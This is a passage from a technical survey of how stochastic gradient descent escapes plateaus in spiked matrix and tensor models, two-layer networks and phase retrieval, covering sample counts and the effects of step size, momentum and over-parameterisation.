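For a = 1 this is t^(−1/2), a power law with no visible plateau, although each overlap still has one. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) proves that a power law arises this way in a network with many hidden directions. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) derives scaling laws for a counterpart of the matrix case in which the number of directions grows with the dimension.

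### Equal and nearly equal strengths

When k = 2 and all strengths equal λ, the population loss is −λ²Σm_ij². Rotating the estimates among themselves does not change this sum, so an algorithm can find at most the subspace that the spikes span, not the individual spikes.

Let 𝐌 be the r × r matrix of overlaps. The full equation for the overlaps becomes

d𝐌/dt = 2λ²(𝐌 − 𝐌𝐌ᵀ𝐌),

and G = 𝐌𝐌ᵀ then satisfies a matrix Riccati equation,

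dG/dt = 4λ²G(I − G).

(Ben Arous and colleagues write λ² in place of 4λ², which only changes the unit of time.) Each eigenvalue of G follows its own logistic curve from about 1/n toward one, and the subspace is recovered once all of them are close to one. With λ = 1 and n = 10,000, an eigenvalue that starts at 1/n reaches one half after 2.3 units of time. The starting eigenvalues differ by random factors that do not depend on n, so the delays between them do not grow with n, and the spikes do not have separate plateaus. Individual overlaps can rise and fall along the way, so they are a poor measure of progress here.

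The singular vectors of 𝐌 do not change during this noise-free flow, so the random start determines which mixture of the spikes each estimate ends up as.

Equal strengths cause no such difficulty for tensors, because the loss for k ≥ 3 depends on rotations within the subspace and is lowest when each estimate matches a single spike. The order in which the spikes emerge depends only on the random start. In a noise-free example with four equally strong spikes and k = 3, Ben Arous and colleagues show all four emerging one by one in a permuted order.

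The theory for matrices covers strengths that are clearly separated or exactly equal. Neither the theorems for online SGD nor those for Langevin dynamics apply when the gap between the strengths is small but nonzero, and perhaps shrinks as n grows. Ben Arous and colleagues leave this case to future work.

For strengths of 1.1 and 1 at n = 10,000, the noise-free equations suggest that m₁₁ will be only about 1.5 times as large as m₁₂ when it escapes, which is less than the typical random difference at the start. The factor would reach 10 only at n = 10²². The run should therefore behave at first as if the strengths were equal and find the subspace after about two units of time. The estimates must then rotate within the subspace until each matches one spike. Near the correct arrangement, the remaining angle shrinks at the rate (λ₁ − λ₂)², or by a factor of e every 100 units. This last stage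 accounts for at most 0.5% of the total fall in the loss, so it would be almost impossible to see in a loss curve. A proof would have to show that noise does not disturb such a slow rotation.

### How many samples each method needs

The table lists, up to constants, the sample counts that Ben Arous and colleagues prove sufficient. Here ρ = λ_r/λ₁ is the ratio of the smallest spike strength to the largest. For odd k, "all spikes" means those that the signs of the initial overlaps allow.

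| Task | Online SGD | Gradient flow | Langevin dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| k ≥ 3, one spike | n^(k−2) log n | n^α for any α > k − 2 | Same as gradient flow, if λ₁ is well above λ₂ |
| k ≥ 3, all spikes | n^(k−2) log n | n^(k−1) | n^(k−1), if each strength is well above the next |
| k = 2, distinct strengths, strongest spike | As for all spikes | n^α for any α > 0 | n^α for any α > 0 |
| k = 2, distinct strengths, all spikes | n^((1−ρ²)/2) (log n)² | n^α for any α > 1 − ρ² | n^α for any α > 1 − ρ² |
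| k = 2, equal strengths, subspace | (log n)³ | n^α for any α > 0 | n^α for any α > 0 |

For online SGD on tensors, having several spikes does not change the power of n. The escape times of the spikes differ only by constant factors.

Gradient flow and Langevin dynamics seem to need n times as many samples to recover all the spikes as to recover one. Ben Arous and colleagues attribute this difference to their method of proof. They can show, as in the single-spike proof, that the push of the data noise on each overlap stays at about 1/√n long enough for one spike to emerge. After that, the estimates depend on the noise in a complicated way, and the only available bound on the push is a constant. Online SGD avoids the problem because every new sample is independent of the current estimates.

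The August 2026 version of the Langevin paper repeats this explanation and adds that no lower bound is known between n^(k−2) and n^(k−1), so it is still open whether reusing the data makes the later spikes harder to find. The earlier results on trapping are a reason for caution, since fixed noise can affect a run in ways that the population loss does not show.

Langevin dynamics also comes with a condition on the strengths. To recover the strongest spike with probability 1 − 1/η for k ≥ 3, the theorem requires

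λ₁ > C (η√(log η))^(k−2) λ₂

for some constant C. Part of this is unavoidable, because the random start can favour the wrong pair. The rest is there because the injected random motion might change the ranking of the overlaps near the start. Gradient flow has no such motion, and its theorem needs no gap at all, but it guarantees recovery only up to a permutation. The same guarantee for Langevin dynamics with close strengths remains unproved.

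A rough estimate suggests that the random motion should rarely alter the ranking. With n^α samples and α > k − 2, the signal is strong enough that the time to the first escape tends to zero, in units where the injected noise has constant strength. In that time, the random motion changes an overlap by much less than 1/√n.

The number of samples required for online SGD on matrices may reflect a real limitation. For a single spike, (log n)² samples are enough, but for several distinct strengths the theorem requires a power of n, and the exponent rises as the strengths move further apart. With strengths 3 and 1, the requirement is n^(4/9), which is about 60 at n = 10,000. Ben Arous and colleagues trace the larger requirement to the operation that makes the estimates perpendicular again after each step. This operation mixes the estimates slightly, so an estimate already aligned with its spike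 keeps disturbing the small overlaps of the others. Controlling this disturbance takes smaller steps and therefore more samples.

### Simulations with two and three spikes

Ben Arous and colleagues ran online SGD with n = 500 and strengths 3, 2 and 1. For k = 3, they used 3,200 samples and a step of 0.0003, and the run recovered the three spikes in a permuted order. For k = 2, they used only 230 samples and a step of 0.002, and the run achieved exact recovery. These are single runs, so they do not show how often a permutation occurs.

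The escape formula is consistent with the length of the tensor run. Each sample advances the flow by 0.0003 × √500 ≈ 0.0067 units of time. If the spikes started with overlaps of 1/√n and emerged in order of strength, they would reach an overlap of 0.5 after about 110, 250 and 1,000 samples. The run's 3,200 samples would be enough even if the weakest spike's initial overlap were a third of the typical size.

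Another matrix run, with strengths 2 and 1, used only 70 samples and a step of 0.006. The overlaps m₁₁ and m₂₂ both rose clearly above the noise, but then the run became unstable. Ben Arous and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger sample count in their theorem is not just an artefact of the proof. The run shows that a step can be small enough for the spikes to emerge but still too large for the estimates to remain stable, though one run at n = 500 cannot confirm the power of n.

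For gradient flow on tensors with k = 3, the experiments used n = 1,000 and 1,000 samples. With strengths 3, 2 and 1, the flow again found all three spikes in a permuted order. With strengths 2, 1 and 0.1, it found two and never recovered the third. A longer run would probably not have found it. For a spike of strength λ, the drift from a random start outweighs the noise in the data only if the number of samples exceeds about n^(k−2)/λ². That threshold is 1,000 for λ = 1, equal to the number of samples used, and 100,000 for λ = 0.1. A plateau in the loss at the end of a run can therefore mean either that another spike will emerge later or that the remaining spikes are too weak for this method to find in the available data.

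## 2022 to 2026: plateaus in two-layer networks and phase retrieval

For a spiked matrix above the threshold, gradient noise moves every run away from zero overlap, so the first plateau always ends. Small neural networks can also reach plateaus that noise does little to end, and the random initialization determines which runs reach them.

### Two clusters and two hidden units

Ben Arous and colleagues (2022) train a network to separate two clusters of points. Inputs z with label 1 lie around a unit vector μ, and inputs with label 0 lie around −μ. Both labels are equally common, and each coordinate has Gaussian noise of variance 1/λ. The network has two hidden units with weight vectors x₁ and x₂ and output weights w₁ and w₂. It computes

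w₁ max(0, ⟨x₁, z⟩) + w₂ max(0, ⟨x₂, z⟩),

and an S-shaped function turns the result into a probability of label 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, plus κ/2 times the sum of all squared weights.

Seven summary statistics describe this network. Their equations simplify when the clusters are tight, in the limit of large λ taken after the limit of large n. With m_i = ⟨x_i, μ⟩,

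dm_i/dt = ½p_i w_i − κm_i,

dw_i/dt = ½p_i m_i − κw_i,

where p_i is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label on the cluster that activates unit i. The overlap m_i starts near zero and takes the sign of w_i. From then on the two support each other, and w_i never changes sign. A unit with a positive output weight therefore learns the cluster at μ, and one with a negative output weight learns the cluster at −μ.

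The output weights start as independent normal random variables, so they have opposite signs in half of all runs. In those runs, each unit learns a different cluster, and the network reaches the best classifier in on the order of n steps. In the other half, both units learn the same cluster. If both output weights are positive, the probability of label 1 never falls below ½, so the network labels everything 1 and gets half the data wrong.

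These bad runs converge just as quickly, to a quarter-circle of fixed points with m_i = w_i and

w₁² + w₂² = log((1 − 2κ)/(2κ)).

For κ = 0.1, the loss is 0.60 on the quarter-circle and 0.50 at the best classifier, compared with 0.69 for a network with all weights zero. Ben Arous and colleagues ran 500 simulations with n = 500, and about half had reached the good solution after 100n steps, as predicted.

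### Why noise does not end this plateau

The quarter-circle is unstable only at its ends, where one unit has zero weight. If that unit's w and m become slightly negative, they grow in magnitude at the rate ¼ − κ and the unit learns the missing cluster. A run elsewhere on the quarter-circle would first have to move to an end.

Since m_i ≈ w_i, the gradient noise from each sample changes w₁ and w₂ in proportion to their current values. It can make both larger or both smaller, but it does not change their ratio. In the limiting equation for deviations scaled by √n, the noise has covariance κ²w_iw_j. This matrix has rank one, so the noise acts in a single direction, and a unit with zero weight receives none.

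In a spiked matrix, by contrast, noise also acts at m = 0. In the cluster problem, crossing to the good solution requires noise in the data. According to Ben Arous and colleagues, the crossing then happens on a much longer timescale, for which they give no formula.

### Four clusters and the benefit of extra units

The same paper studies a version of the XOR problem, in which no single straight boundary separates the two classes. The clusters around μ and −μ have label 1, and those around ν and −ν, where ν is perpendicular to μ, have label 0. A good classifier needs at least one hidden unit for each cluster.

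A unit with a positive output weight learns the cluster at μ or −μ, depending on the sign of its initial overlap with μ, and a unit with a negative output weight learns the cluster at ν or −ν, depending on the sign of its initial overlap with ν. The sign determines the outcome even though the initial overlap is only of size 1/√n. Each unit is equally likely to end at any of the four centres.

With four units there are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely assignments, and 24 of them cover all four clusters. A run therefore has a 24/256 = 3/32 chance, about 9%, of quickly reaching an optimal classifier, and the other 29/32 of runs stop at a worse one. Of all runs, 56% cover three clusters, 33% cover two and 2% cover only one. Simulations with 500 runs, n = 500 and 100n steps agree with the 3/32 and 29/32 fractions.

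For K hidden units, Ben Arous and colleagues add up the cases with j positive output weights:

P(success) = 2^(−K) Σ C(K, j) (1 − 2^(1−j)) (1 − 2^(1+j−K)), with j from 2 to K − 2,

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of K. This is the same as

1 − 4(3/4)^K + 6(1/2)^K − 4(1/4)^K.

The probability that every cluster has at least one unit starting on the right side is 9% at K = 4, 62% at K = 8 and 96% at K = 16. The additional units raise this probability but are not needed to represent the solution. Ben Arous and colleagues present this as a rigorous case of the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that large networks succeed because they contain many small ones, some with a lucky start.

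The loss is nearly the same for these four outcomes. At κ = 0.1, the value used in the simulations, each covered cluster lowers the regularised loss by 0.005, so the outcomes lie between 0.673 and 0.688. The curvature of the loss is more informative. In *High-dimensional SGD aligns with emerging outlier eigenspaces*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2024) proved that the output-layer Hessian has four outlier eigenvalues when the run reaches an optimal classifier and fewer when it reaches a suboptimal one. Computing these eigenvalues requires labelled test data but no knowledge of μ and ν.

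### Plateaus in steps: leap complexity

Plateaus can also follow one another because each thing learned makes the next one easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, study targets that depend on a few of the n input coordinates. Take inputs whose coordinates are independently +1 or −1, and compare

z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

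The single product and the sum depend on the same four coordinates. For the product, online SGD has to find all four at once, and at a random start the gradient's correlation with them is only of order n^(−3/2). For the sum, online SGD can find z₁ from the first term, use z₁ to find z₂ from the second, and so on.

The leap L measures this difference. If we write the target as a sum of products and add them one at a time, L is the largest number of new coordinates in any step, using the order that makes this number as small as possible. It is 4 for the single product and 1 for the sum. For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace the powers of each coordinate, and each new coordinate counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial. A single Hermite polynomial of degree k therefore has leap k, the same as its information exponent.

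Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD needs about n^max(L−1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors, for almost all choices of coefficients. For a single product of k coordinates, this is n^(k−1), the same as for a spiked tensor of order k. The longest plateau determines the total time.

Their main illustration has n = 100, 300 hidden units and the target

z₁ + z₁…z₅ + z₁…z₉ + z₁…z₁₄.

The four products add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new coordinates in turn. The test error falls in four steps, after roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ samples. With n = 100, the last step takes on the order of 100 million samples. Without the three shorter products, the leap would be 14 and, under the conjecture, training would take n¹³, or 10²⁶, samples.

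In a target with leaps, the later coordinates are almost undetectable until the network has learned the earlier ones. This differs from the sequential recovery of spikes, where finding the first spike does not speed up recovery of the second.

The proof covers less than the conjecture. It applies to a representative class of targets on Gaussian inputs, and to an algorithm that trains the two layers separately with modified gradient steps. It establishes the stepwise pattern only when the leaps get larger during the run.

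### Plateaus while a network learns an unknown function

A network may also have to learn a direction v and an unknown function f along it. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023) study this problem in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*. The labels are y = f(⟨v, z⟩) with Gaussian z, and the output of a very wide network is the average of w_i g(⟨x_i, z⟩) over its units. The hidden weight vectors x_i have length one, and the output weights w_i learn 1/ε times as fast as the hidden weights.

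Let f_k and g_k be the coefficients of f and g in normalised Hermite polynomials, and let m_i = ⟨x_i, v⟩. In high dimension the population loss becomes

½ Σ D_k², with D_k = f_k − g_k avg(w m^k),

where avg is the average over units. Gradient flow then gives, for each unit,

ε dw/dt = Σ g_k m^k D_k,

dm/dt = w(1 − m²) Σ k g_k m^(k−1) D_k.

At a random start every m is nearly zero, so at first the network can fit only the constant f₀, which takes time of order ε. To find the next time, keep only the terms with k = 1 and treat D₁ as still equal to f₁:

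dw/dt = (g₁f₁/ε) m, dm/dt = g₁f₁ w.

Together these make w and m grow at the rate g₁f₁/√ε. Their product starts at order √ε and grows at twice that rate, so it reaches order one at

t ≈ √ε log(1/ε) / (4g₁f₁).

By then w has size ε^(−1/4) and m has size ε^(1/4). The quadratic term makes m grow at a relative rate proportional to w, so the next step takes time of order ε^(1/4). Berthier and colleagues propose that the pattern continues with higher degrees.

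| Part of f | When the network learns it | Size at ε = 10⁻⁸, with g₁f₁ = 1 and other constants omitted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Order ε, with a factor log(1/ε) for high accuracy | 10⁻⁸ | Proved as an upper bound in 2026 |
| Linear | √ε log(1/ε)/(4g₁f₁) | 0.0005 | Proved as an upper bound in 2026 |
| Quadratic | c₂ε^(1/4) | 0.01 | Conjectured |
| Degree l ≥ 3 | c_l ε^(1/(2l)) | 0.05 for l = 3 | Conjectured |

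None of these times depends on n. Berthier and colleagues find that SGD can follow this path with on the order of n samples for any fixed degree. In the kernel regime, where networks stay close to their starting weights, learning degree l takes on the order of n^l samples. The loss curves in the two regimes may look alike, but they have different causes.

The linear part f₁ makes this speed possible. If f₀ and f₁ are both zero, the overlaps stay at zero in the limit, and the proposed order fails. The plateau's length then depends on n, as it does for a spiked matrix or tensor. If g_k is zero for some degree k, the network never learns the degree-k part of f.

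Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, proved that an infinitely wide network learns the constant and linear parts within the predicted times if all f_k and g_k are positive. They also found that the argument for the higher degrees was flawed because it dropped the parts already learned. An error D₁ of order ε^(1/4) can remain in the linear part, and an error of that size affects m as strongly as the whole quadratic term does. The network therefore has to learn the quadratic part while keeping the constant and linear parts nearly fixed. A small fraction of the units grows strongly, and the rest rearrange to preserve those parts. The time ε^(1/4) is still the natural scale for this stage, but the constant c₂ and the later steps remain open.

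### Phase retrieval with unequal data directions

All these models give every input direction the same variance. In *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal v from squared measurements y = ⟨z, v⟩². The problem comes from imaging, where detectors record intensity but not phase. The variances q_i of the coordinates of the input z follow a power law, q_i proportional to i^(−a) with a > 1, and sum to one.

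The population loss depends on only two numbers, s = Σ q_i x_i² and u = Σ q_i x_i v_i, where u is the overlap weighted by variance. With v scaled so that Σ q_i v_i² = 1, the loss is

3s² − 2s − 4u² + 3,

and gradient flow gives

dx_i/dt = 4q_i(1 − 3s)x_i + 8q_i u v_i.

The current values of these two numbers are not enough to determine their later values, because the rate of change of u involves Σ q_i² x_i v_i, whose rate of change involves Σ q_i³ x_i v_i, and so on without end. The same difficulty arises for gradient flow on one fixed noisy matrix.

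During the plateau s is close to zero. If every x_i grows like e^(ρt), the equation gives x_i = 8q_i u v_i/(ρ − 4q_i). Inserting this into the definition of u leaves a condition for the growth rate ρ:

Σ 8q_i² v_i²/(ρ − 4q_i) = 1.

The overlap u starts at order 1/√n, so the escape takes about (log n)/(2ρ). Unequal variances thus change the rate but do not remove the log n factor. A larger a puts more of the variance into the leading directions and raises ρ. If the total variance were the same but split equally among all directions, ρ would be only 12/n.

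Braun and colleagues prove that, after the escape, u and s take additional time of at most order η^(−2a/(a−1)) log(1/η) to come within η of one. This bound may be loose, since a rough calculation from the linearised equations gives η^(−a/(a−1)). For a = 2, the rough calculation gives u = 0.99 after about 70 units of time.

By then the loss is almost zero, but most coordinates of x are still wrong. Near the solution, the error in coordinate i shrinks at the rate 8q_i, so the mean squared error between x and v falls in proportion to

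(1/n) Σ e^(−16q_i τ),

where τ is the time since u and s settled. Coordinate i becomes accurate only when τ reaches order i^a. Over a long middle period, the share of the error that has disappeared is about

Γ(1 − 1/a) (16τ/H)^(1/a) / n, with H = Σ j^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function. The power law therefore describes how much the run has learned, not how much error is left.

The table works out these formulas for n = 10,000, assuming that all coordinates of v have the same size.

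| a | Growth rate ρ | Time to escape | Exponent in the proved bound for u and s | Time to halve the mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 6 | 29,000 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.3 million |
| 4 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 20 trillion |

As a rises, the overlap escapes and settles sooner, but the squared error takes far longer to fall. The delay now comes at the end of the run instead of the beginning, and it appears only in the squared error. It matters little for predictions on similar data, which hardly use the low-variance directions, but an accurate reconstruction of v needs those directions.

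The last column relies partly on simulation, because the theorem's error term grows with τ² and is too large at those times. In the 2025 preprint, Braun and colleagues compared the simplified equations with the full dynamics at n = 300 and found that they agreed. In runs with n = 500, 2,000 and 5,000, the dimension affected u only once u was close to one. They also simulated online SGD, which went through the same phases with more noise, especially for large a. The theorems cover only gradient flow on the population loss.

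### What limits the comparison with practical training

Most of these results require Gaussian inputs or independent coordinates. Gheissari and Jagannath showed that the equations for visible changes often still hold when the input distribution changes, but they too assume independent coordinates. In phase retrieval, unequal variances alone can change the results considerably. Braun and colleagues chose variances that follow a power law because the variances of image data and text embeddings often decay slowly in this way, so equal variances are probably less realistic.

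The targets also depend on one or a few directions. With many directions, the separate drops can merge into a smooth curve, as they do with many spikes.

The sample counts assume that the algorithm uses each sample once. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing data would reduce the number of samples needed from n^(L−1) to about n^(L/2) when the leap L is at least two. The online exponents may therefore not apply to training that makes many passes over one dataset.

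The training procedure also matters. The analysis by Berthier and colleagues requires the output weights to learn much faster than the hidden weights, and the learning times it predicts separate only slowly as ε falls. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the linear and quadratic parts would be learned at times of about 0.02 and 0.1, ignoring the unknown constant in the second. That gap is hardly large enough for a clear plateau. The analysis also starts with output weights of order 1/K for K units. Common software uses 1/√K, which puts very wide networks in the kernel regime, where the plateaus have a different cause.

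## How step size, momentum and extra parameters change the plateau

### The step constant for a matrix

For online SGD on a spiked matrix, the limiting equations show how the step-size constant c affects both the plateau and the accuracy reached after it.

Once r² has settled at c, a small overlap grows at the rate 4(λ − c), so growth from 1/√n to a visible size takes a time of about log n/(8(λ − c)). One unit of time is n/c steps, so the plateau lasts about

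n log n / (8c(λ − c)) steps.

The run then settles at the informative fixed point, where the squared cosine of the angle between x and the spike is (λ − c)/λ.

The plateau formula contains c twice because a larger step moves the estimate further with each sample but also adds gradient noise, which shrinks the overlap faster. The product c(λ − c) is largest at c = λ/2, so the shortest plateau is n log n/(2λ²). At that step size, however, the estimate reaches a squared cosine of only one half, an angle of 45°. The table shows this trade-off for λ = 2 and n = 10,000.

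| c | Steps on the plateau | Final squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60,600 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 15,400 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 11,500 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 15,400 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 60,600 | 0.05 |

The constants c and λ − c give the same plateau, but the smaller one always ends closer to the spike, so there is no reason to go above λ/2. If the data are stored, the leading eigenvector of the averaged samples begins to reveal the spike at n/(2λ²) samples. Even with the best constant, online SGD needs log n times as many, or 9.2 times at n = 10,000.

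The best step size for escaping the plateau is too large for an accurate estimate, so it makes sense to reduce c once the overlap is visible. When the squared length of x is close to λ, each step changes r² by about −(8λc/n)(r² − c), so r² falls fastest when c = r²/2. If c is kept at r²/2 as r² shrinks, r² is about n/(2λs) after s further steps, and the squared sine of the angle is about n/(2λ²s). A decreasing step therefore removes the accuracy limit that a constant step imposes, and its error matches that of the leading eigenvector computed from s samples.

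In a numerical solution of the equations with λ = 2 and n = 10,000, a typical run that starts with c = 1 and switches to the decreasing step halfway up the rise reaches a squared cosine of 0.95 after about 37,000 samples. A run with c = 0.1 throughout would end at the same accuracy, but would still be on its plateau after 37,000 samples.

These results are calculations from the limiting equations, not theorems. The plateau formula combines two limits heuristically, as it did for c = 1, and the 2022 theorem does not cover a step constant that changes during the run.

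### Momentum acts like a larger step

Momentum carries part of each step over into the next one:

p_ℓ = βp_(ℓ−1) − δ∇L(x_(ℓ−1), Y_ℓ),

x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + p_ℓ,

with β between 0 and 1. Jagannath, Jones-McCormick and Sarangian (2025), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD: Momentum and Adaptive Step-sizes*, extended the 2022 theorem to this algorithm. With δ = c/n, the equations for the spiked model become

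dm/dt = (2m/(1 − β)) (λk m^(k−2) − kR^(2(k−1))),

dr²/dt = −(4kR^(2(k−1))/(1 − β)²) ((1 − β)r² − c).

With c* = c/(1 − β), these are the equations of plain SGD with step constant c*, except that time runs faster by a factor of 1/(1 − β). A larger step constant also means fewer steps per unit of time, so the two algorithms agree step for step. This is because each gradient enters the current step in full, the next with weight β, the one after with weight β², and so on, and these weights add up to 1/(1 − β). At β = 0.9 this takes about ten steps, during which the overlap hardly changes when n is large.

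For a matrix, momentum therefore raises the critical signal strength from c to c* = c/(1 − β), and the plateau lasts n log n/(8c*(λ − c*)) steps. With λ = 2 and c = 0.1, adding momentum with β = 0.9 shortens the plateau from 60,600 steps to 11,500. Raising c to 1 without momentum has the same effect. If c is already 1, adding the same momentum raises c* to 10, and the run never escapes the plateau because c* exceeds λ.

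The theorem assumes that β stays fixed as n grows, so it does not rule out a benefit from momentum that averages over a number of steps comparable to n.

### Normalised gradients

Jagannath and colleagues also study a version of SGD that discards the length of the gradient. It replaces ∇L by √n ∇L/‖∇L‖, so every step has length c/√n. In the limit,

dm/dt = √k (λ(m/R)^(k−1) − R^(k−1)m),

dr²/dt = −2√k R^(k−1)r² + c.

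In high dimension, noise accounts for almost all of the gradient's length, which is about 2√(kn) R^(k−1). Dividing the gradient by its length is therefore equivalent to running plain SGD with a step constant of c/(2√k R^(k−1)), which falls as x gets longer.

For a matrix, r² settles at c^(2/3)/2 during the plateau, and this number is also the critical λ. (The printed equation for the magnified overlap omits a factor of √k, which would put the threshold at (c/2)^(2/3) instead.) Calling it q, the growth rate near zero gives a plateau of

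n log n / (8q(λ − q)) steps,

the plain formula with q in place of c. The shortest plateau is therefore the same as before, n log n/(2λ²), at q = λ/2. But x lengthens during the escape, the effective step falls, and the final squared cosine is 1 − (q/λ)^(3/2). At the fastest setting that is 0.65 instead of 0.50.

Jagannath and colleagues compared the algorithms on matrices with n = 10,000 and c = 1, for 200,000 steps from random starts. The table lists the formulas' predictions for their three signal strengths.

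| λ | Plateau, plain SGD | Final squared cosine | Plateau, normalised | Final squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No escape | 0 | 76,800 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 57,600 | 0.17 | 32,900 | 0.73 |
| 2.2 | 9,600 | 0.55 | 13,500 | 0.89 |

The simulations are consistent on which runs succeed and how their final accuracies rank. Momentum with β = 0.9 fails at all three strengths. However, comparing runs at equal c favours normalisation, because the same c gives the normalised run a smaller effective step. Plain SGD with c = 0.5 would also escape at λ = 0.8, after the same 76,800 steps, and end at a squared cosine of 0.38. At λ = 2.2 the normalised run spends longer on the plateau.

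For order-3 tensors with c = 1, normalisation lowers the critical λ from 3.08 to 0.91. This helps only warm starts. When the overlap m is near zero, the signal term still contains the factor m^(k−1), so at fixed λ a random start remains behind a barrier.

The benefit is larger where plain SGD is unstable. In a single-index model with f(s) = s³ and vanishing label noise, the true solution is stable under plain SGD only if c < 1/315. A normalised step works for every strictly increasing f and every c, and ends at m = 1 and r² = πc²/8. The result does not depend on f because the gradient always points along the input or directly away from it. After normalisation, only the sign of the error matters, and that sign is the same for every strictly increasing f.

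Jagannath and colleagues illustrate this with f(s) = s⁷ + 4s⁴ at n = 10,000. Plain SGD needed c = 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid exploding gradients, so its million steps covered only 10⁻⁸ units of flow time and the estimate barely moved. The step size alone caused this plateau. Normalised SGD recovered the direction with the same step it had used for s² and s³.

A wider range of usable steps does not necessarily shorten the plateau, though. For phase retrieval without label noise, the shortest plateau implied by the growth rates near zero overlap is about 1.2 n log n samples for plain SGD, at c ≈ 0.08, and about 2.9 n log n for normalised gradients, at c ≈ 0.45. The normalised method is probably slower because it gives no extra weight to samples with large errors.

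### Smoothing a tensor's loss

None of these changes touches the main difficulty with tensors, which is that the signal's slope near zero overlap is proportional to m^(k−1). Smoothing the loss does. Replace the loss at x by its average over nearby points x + sg, where g is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. For k = 3 the signal part m³ becomes

m³ + 3s²m,

so its slope at m = 0 is 3s² instead of zero. For even k, smoothing produces a term proportional to m², and the early growth becomes exponential, as for a matrix.

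Smoothing also changes the noise. For k = 3, the new term in the gradient is proportional to the partial trace of the data, the vector whose ith coordinate is the sum of Y_ijj over j. On the common scale, the spike contributes Sv to this vector and the noise contributes a vector of length about n, so the partial trace has an overlap of about S/n with the spike. At S = n^(3/4), where the best known efficient methods begin to work, this overlap is n^(−1/4). For n = 10,000 it is 0.1, ten times the overlap of a random start.

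Several earlier methods used this idea. *Near-Optimal Tensor PCA via Normalized Stochastic Gradient Ascent with Overparameterization* (Ding, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 algorithm by Anandkumar, Deng, Ge and Mobahi that smooths the objective for k = 3 and reaches S of order n^(3/4), up to logarithms. In 2020, Biroli, Cammarota and Ricci-Tersenghi proposed "averaged gradient descent", which moves along the average of the gradients at many random points around the current estimate. Das and Schramm describe the evidence for it as heuristic calculations and simulations for k = 3.

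### A matrix in place of a vector

Ding, Gu and colleagues get a similar effect by giving the algorithm more parameters than it needs. For even k ≥ 4, they replace the vector x with an n × n matrix W that is meant to approach vvᵀ.

1. Start with W equal to the identity matrix.
2. For each new sample Y, take one gradient step that increases ⟨W⊗…⊗W, Y⟩, with k/2 factors of W, divided by ‖W‖^(k/2−2). Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
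3. Keep the step constant for the first M/log M of the M samples, then halve it after every further M/log M.
4. Return the leading eigenvector of W + Wᵀ.

The measure of progress is α = vᵀWv/‖W‖. If W were xxᵀ for a random unit vector x, α would equal m², or about 1/n. The identity matrix gives every direction the same weight, including the unknown v, and has α = 1/√n. Without noise, α then obeys

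dα/dt = (λk/2) α^(k/2−1) (1 − α²).

Up to a constant, this equation is the same as the one for the growth of the overlap in a spiked tensor problem of order k/2 from an ordinary random start. For k = 4, α therefore grows exponentially, and for k = 6 it grows like the overlap in an order-3 problem.

The extra parameters also add noise. A step of size η adds noise in n² coordinates, which shrinks α by a fraction of about η²n²/2. The signal raises α by a fraction of about ηλα^(k/2−2), which exceeds the shrinkage at the start only if η is below about λn^(−k/4−1). With η near that limit, escaping the plateau takes about n^(k/2)/λ² samples, up to constants and logarithms.

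This rough balance agrees with the theorem, which guarantees recovery with constant probability once λ²M exceeds n^(k/2) by logarithmic factors. On the common scale, S must be of order n^(k/4), whereas plain gradient methods need n^((k−1)/2). For k = 4, n = 10,000 and λ = 1, the required number of samples falls from 10¹² to 10⁸, ignoring logarithmic factors.

For odd k ≥ 5, the algorithm first multiplies every sample by one fixed random unit vector u. This leaves a tensor of even order k − 1 with signal strength λ⟨u, v⟩, or about λ/√n. Since the sign of ⟨u, v⟩ is unknown, two copies run side by side, one increasing the objective and one decreasing it. The algorithm then needs S of order n^((k+1)/4), or n^(k/4) if u is chosen from a partial trace of some of the data. The theorems do not cover k = 3.

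Ding, Gu and colleagues present the result as refuting a conjecture that gradient methods need n^(k−1) samples. The result does not settle whether plain gradient methods, which update a single vector, need that many. The new method is also closer to spectral algorithms than its description suggests. At W = I, the gradient is a partial trace of the sample, so the early steps add up partial traces, which existing spectral methods use directly.

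### Tensors whose factors differ

The identity start relies on the spike being the same vector in every factor. Ding, Lin and Fang (2026), in *Mild Over-Parameterization Benefits Asymmetric Tensor PCA*, study data whose signal is λ v₁⊗v₂⊗…⊗v_k, where k is even and the unit vectors are different. They use k/2 matrices, one for each of the products v₁v₂ᵀ, v₃v₄ᵀ and so on.

Each matrix starts as a scaled identity plus a random rank-one matrix. The signs of both parts matter, so the algorithm tries all 2^k combinations. In each run, it updates one matrix at a time while holding the others fixed, and increases the step size as the alignment grows. It then keeps the step size constant to bring the alignment close to one. Finally, it uses fresh samples to select the best run and refines the result with decreasing step sizes.

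The initial alignment of a pair is about

⟨v₁, v₂⟩/√n + constant/n.

The first term comes from the identity and the second from the random part, so how much the identity helps depends on how similar the two vectors are. If all the vectors are equal, λ²M of order n^(k/2) is enough, as in the symmetric method. If they are unrelated, λ²M must be of order n^(k−2), so S is of order n^((k−2)/2). The two requirements are the same at k = 4, but at k = 6 the second is larger by a factor of n in samples.

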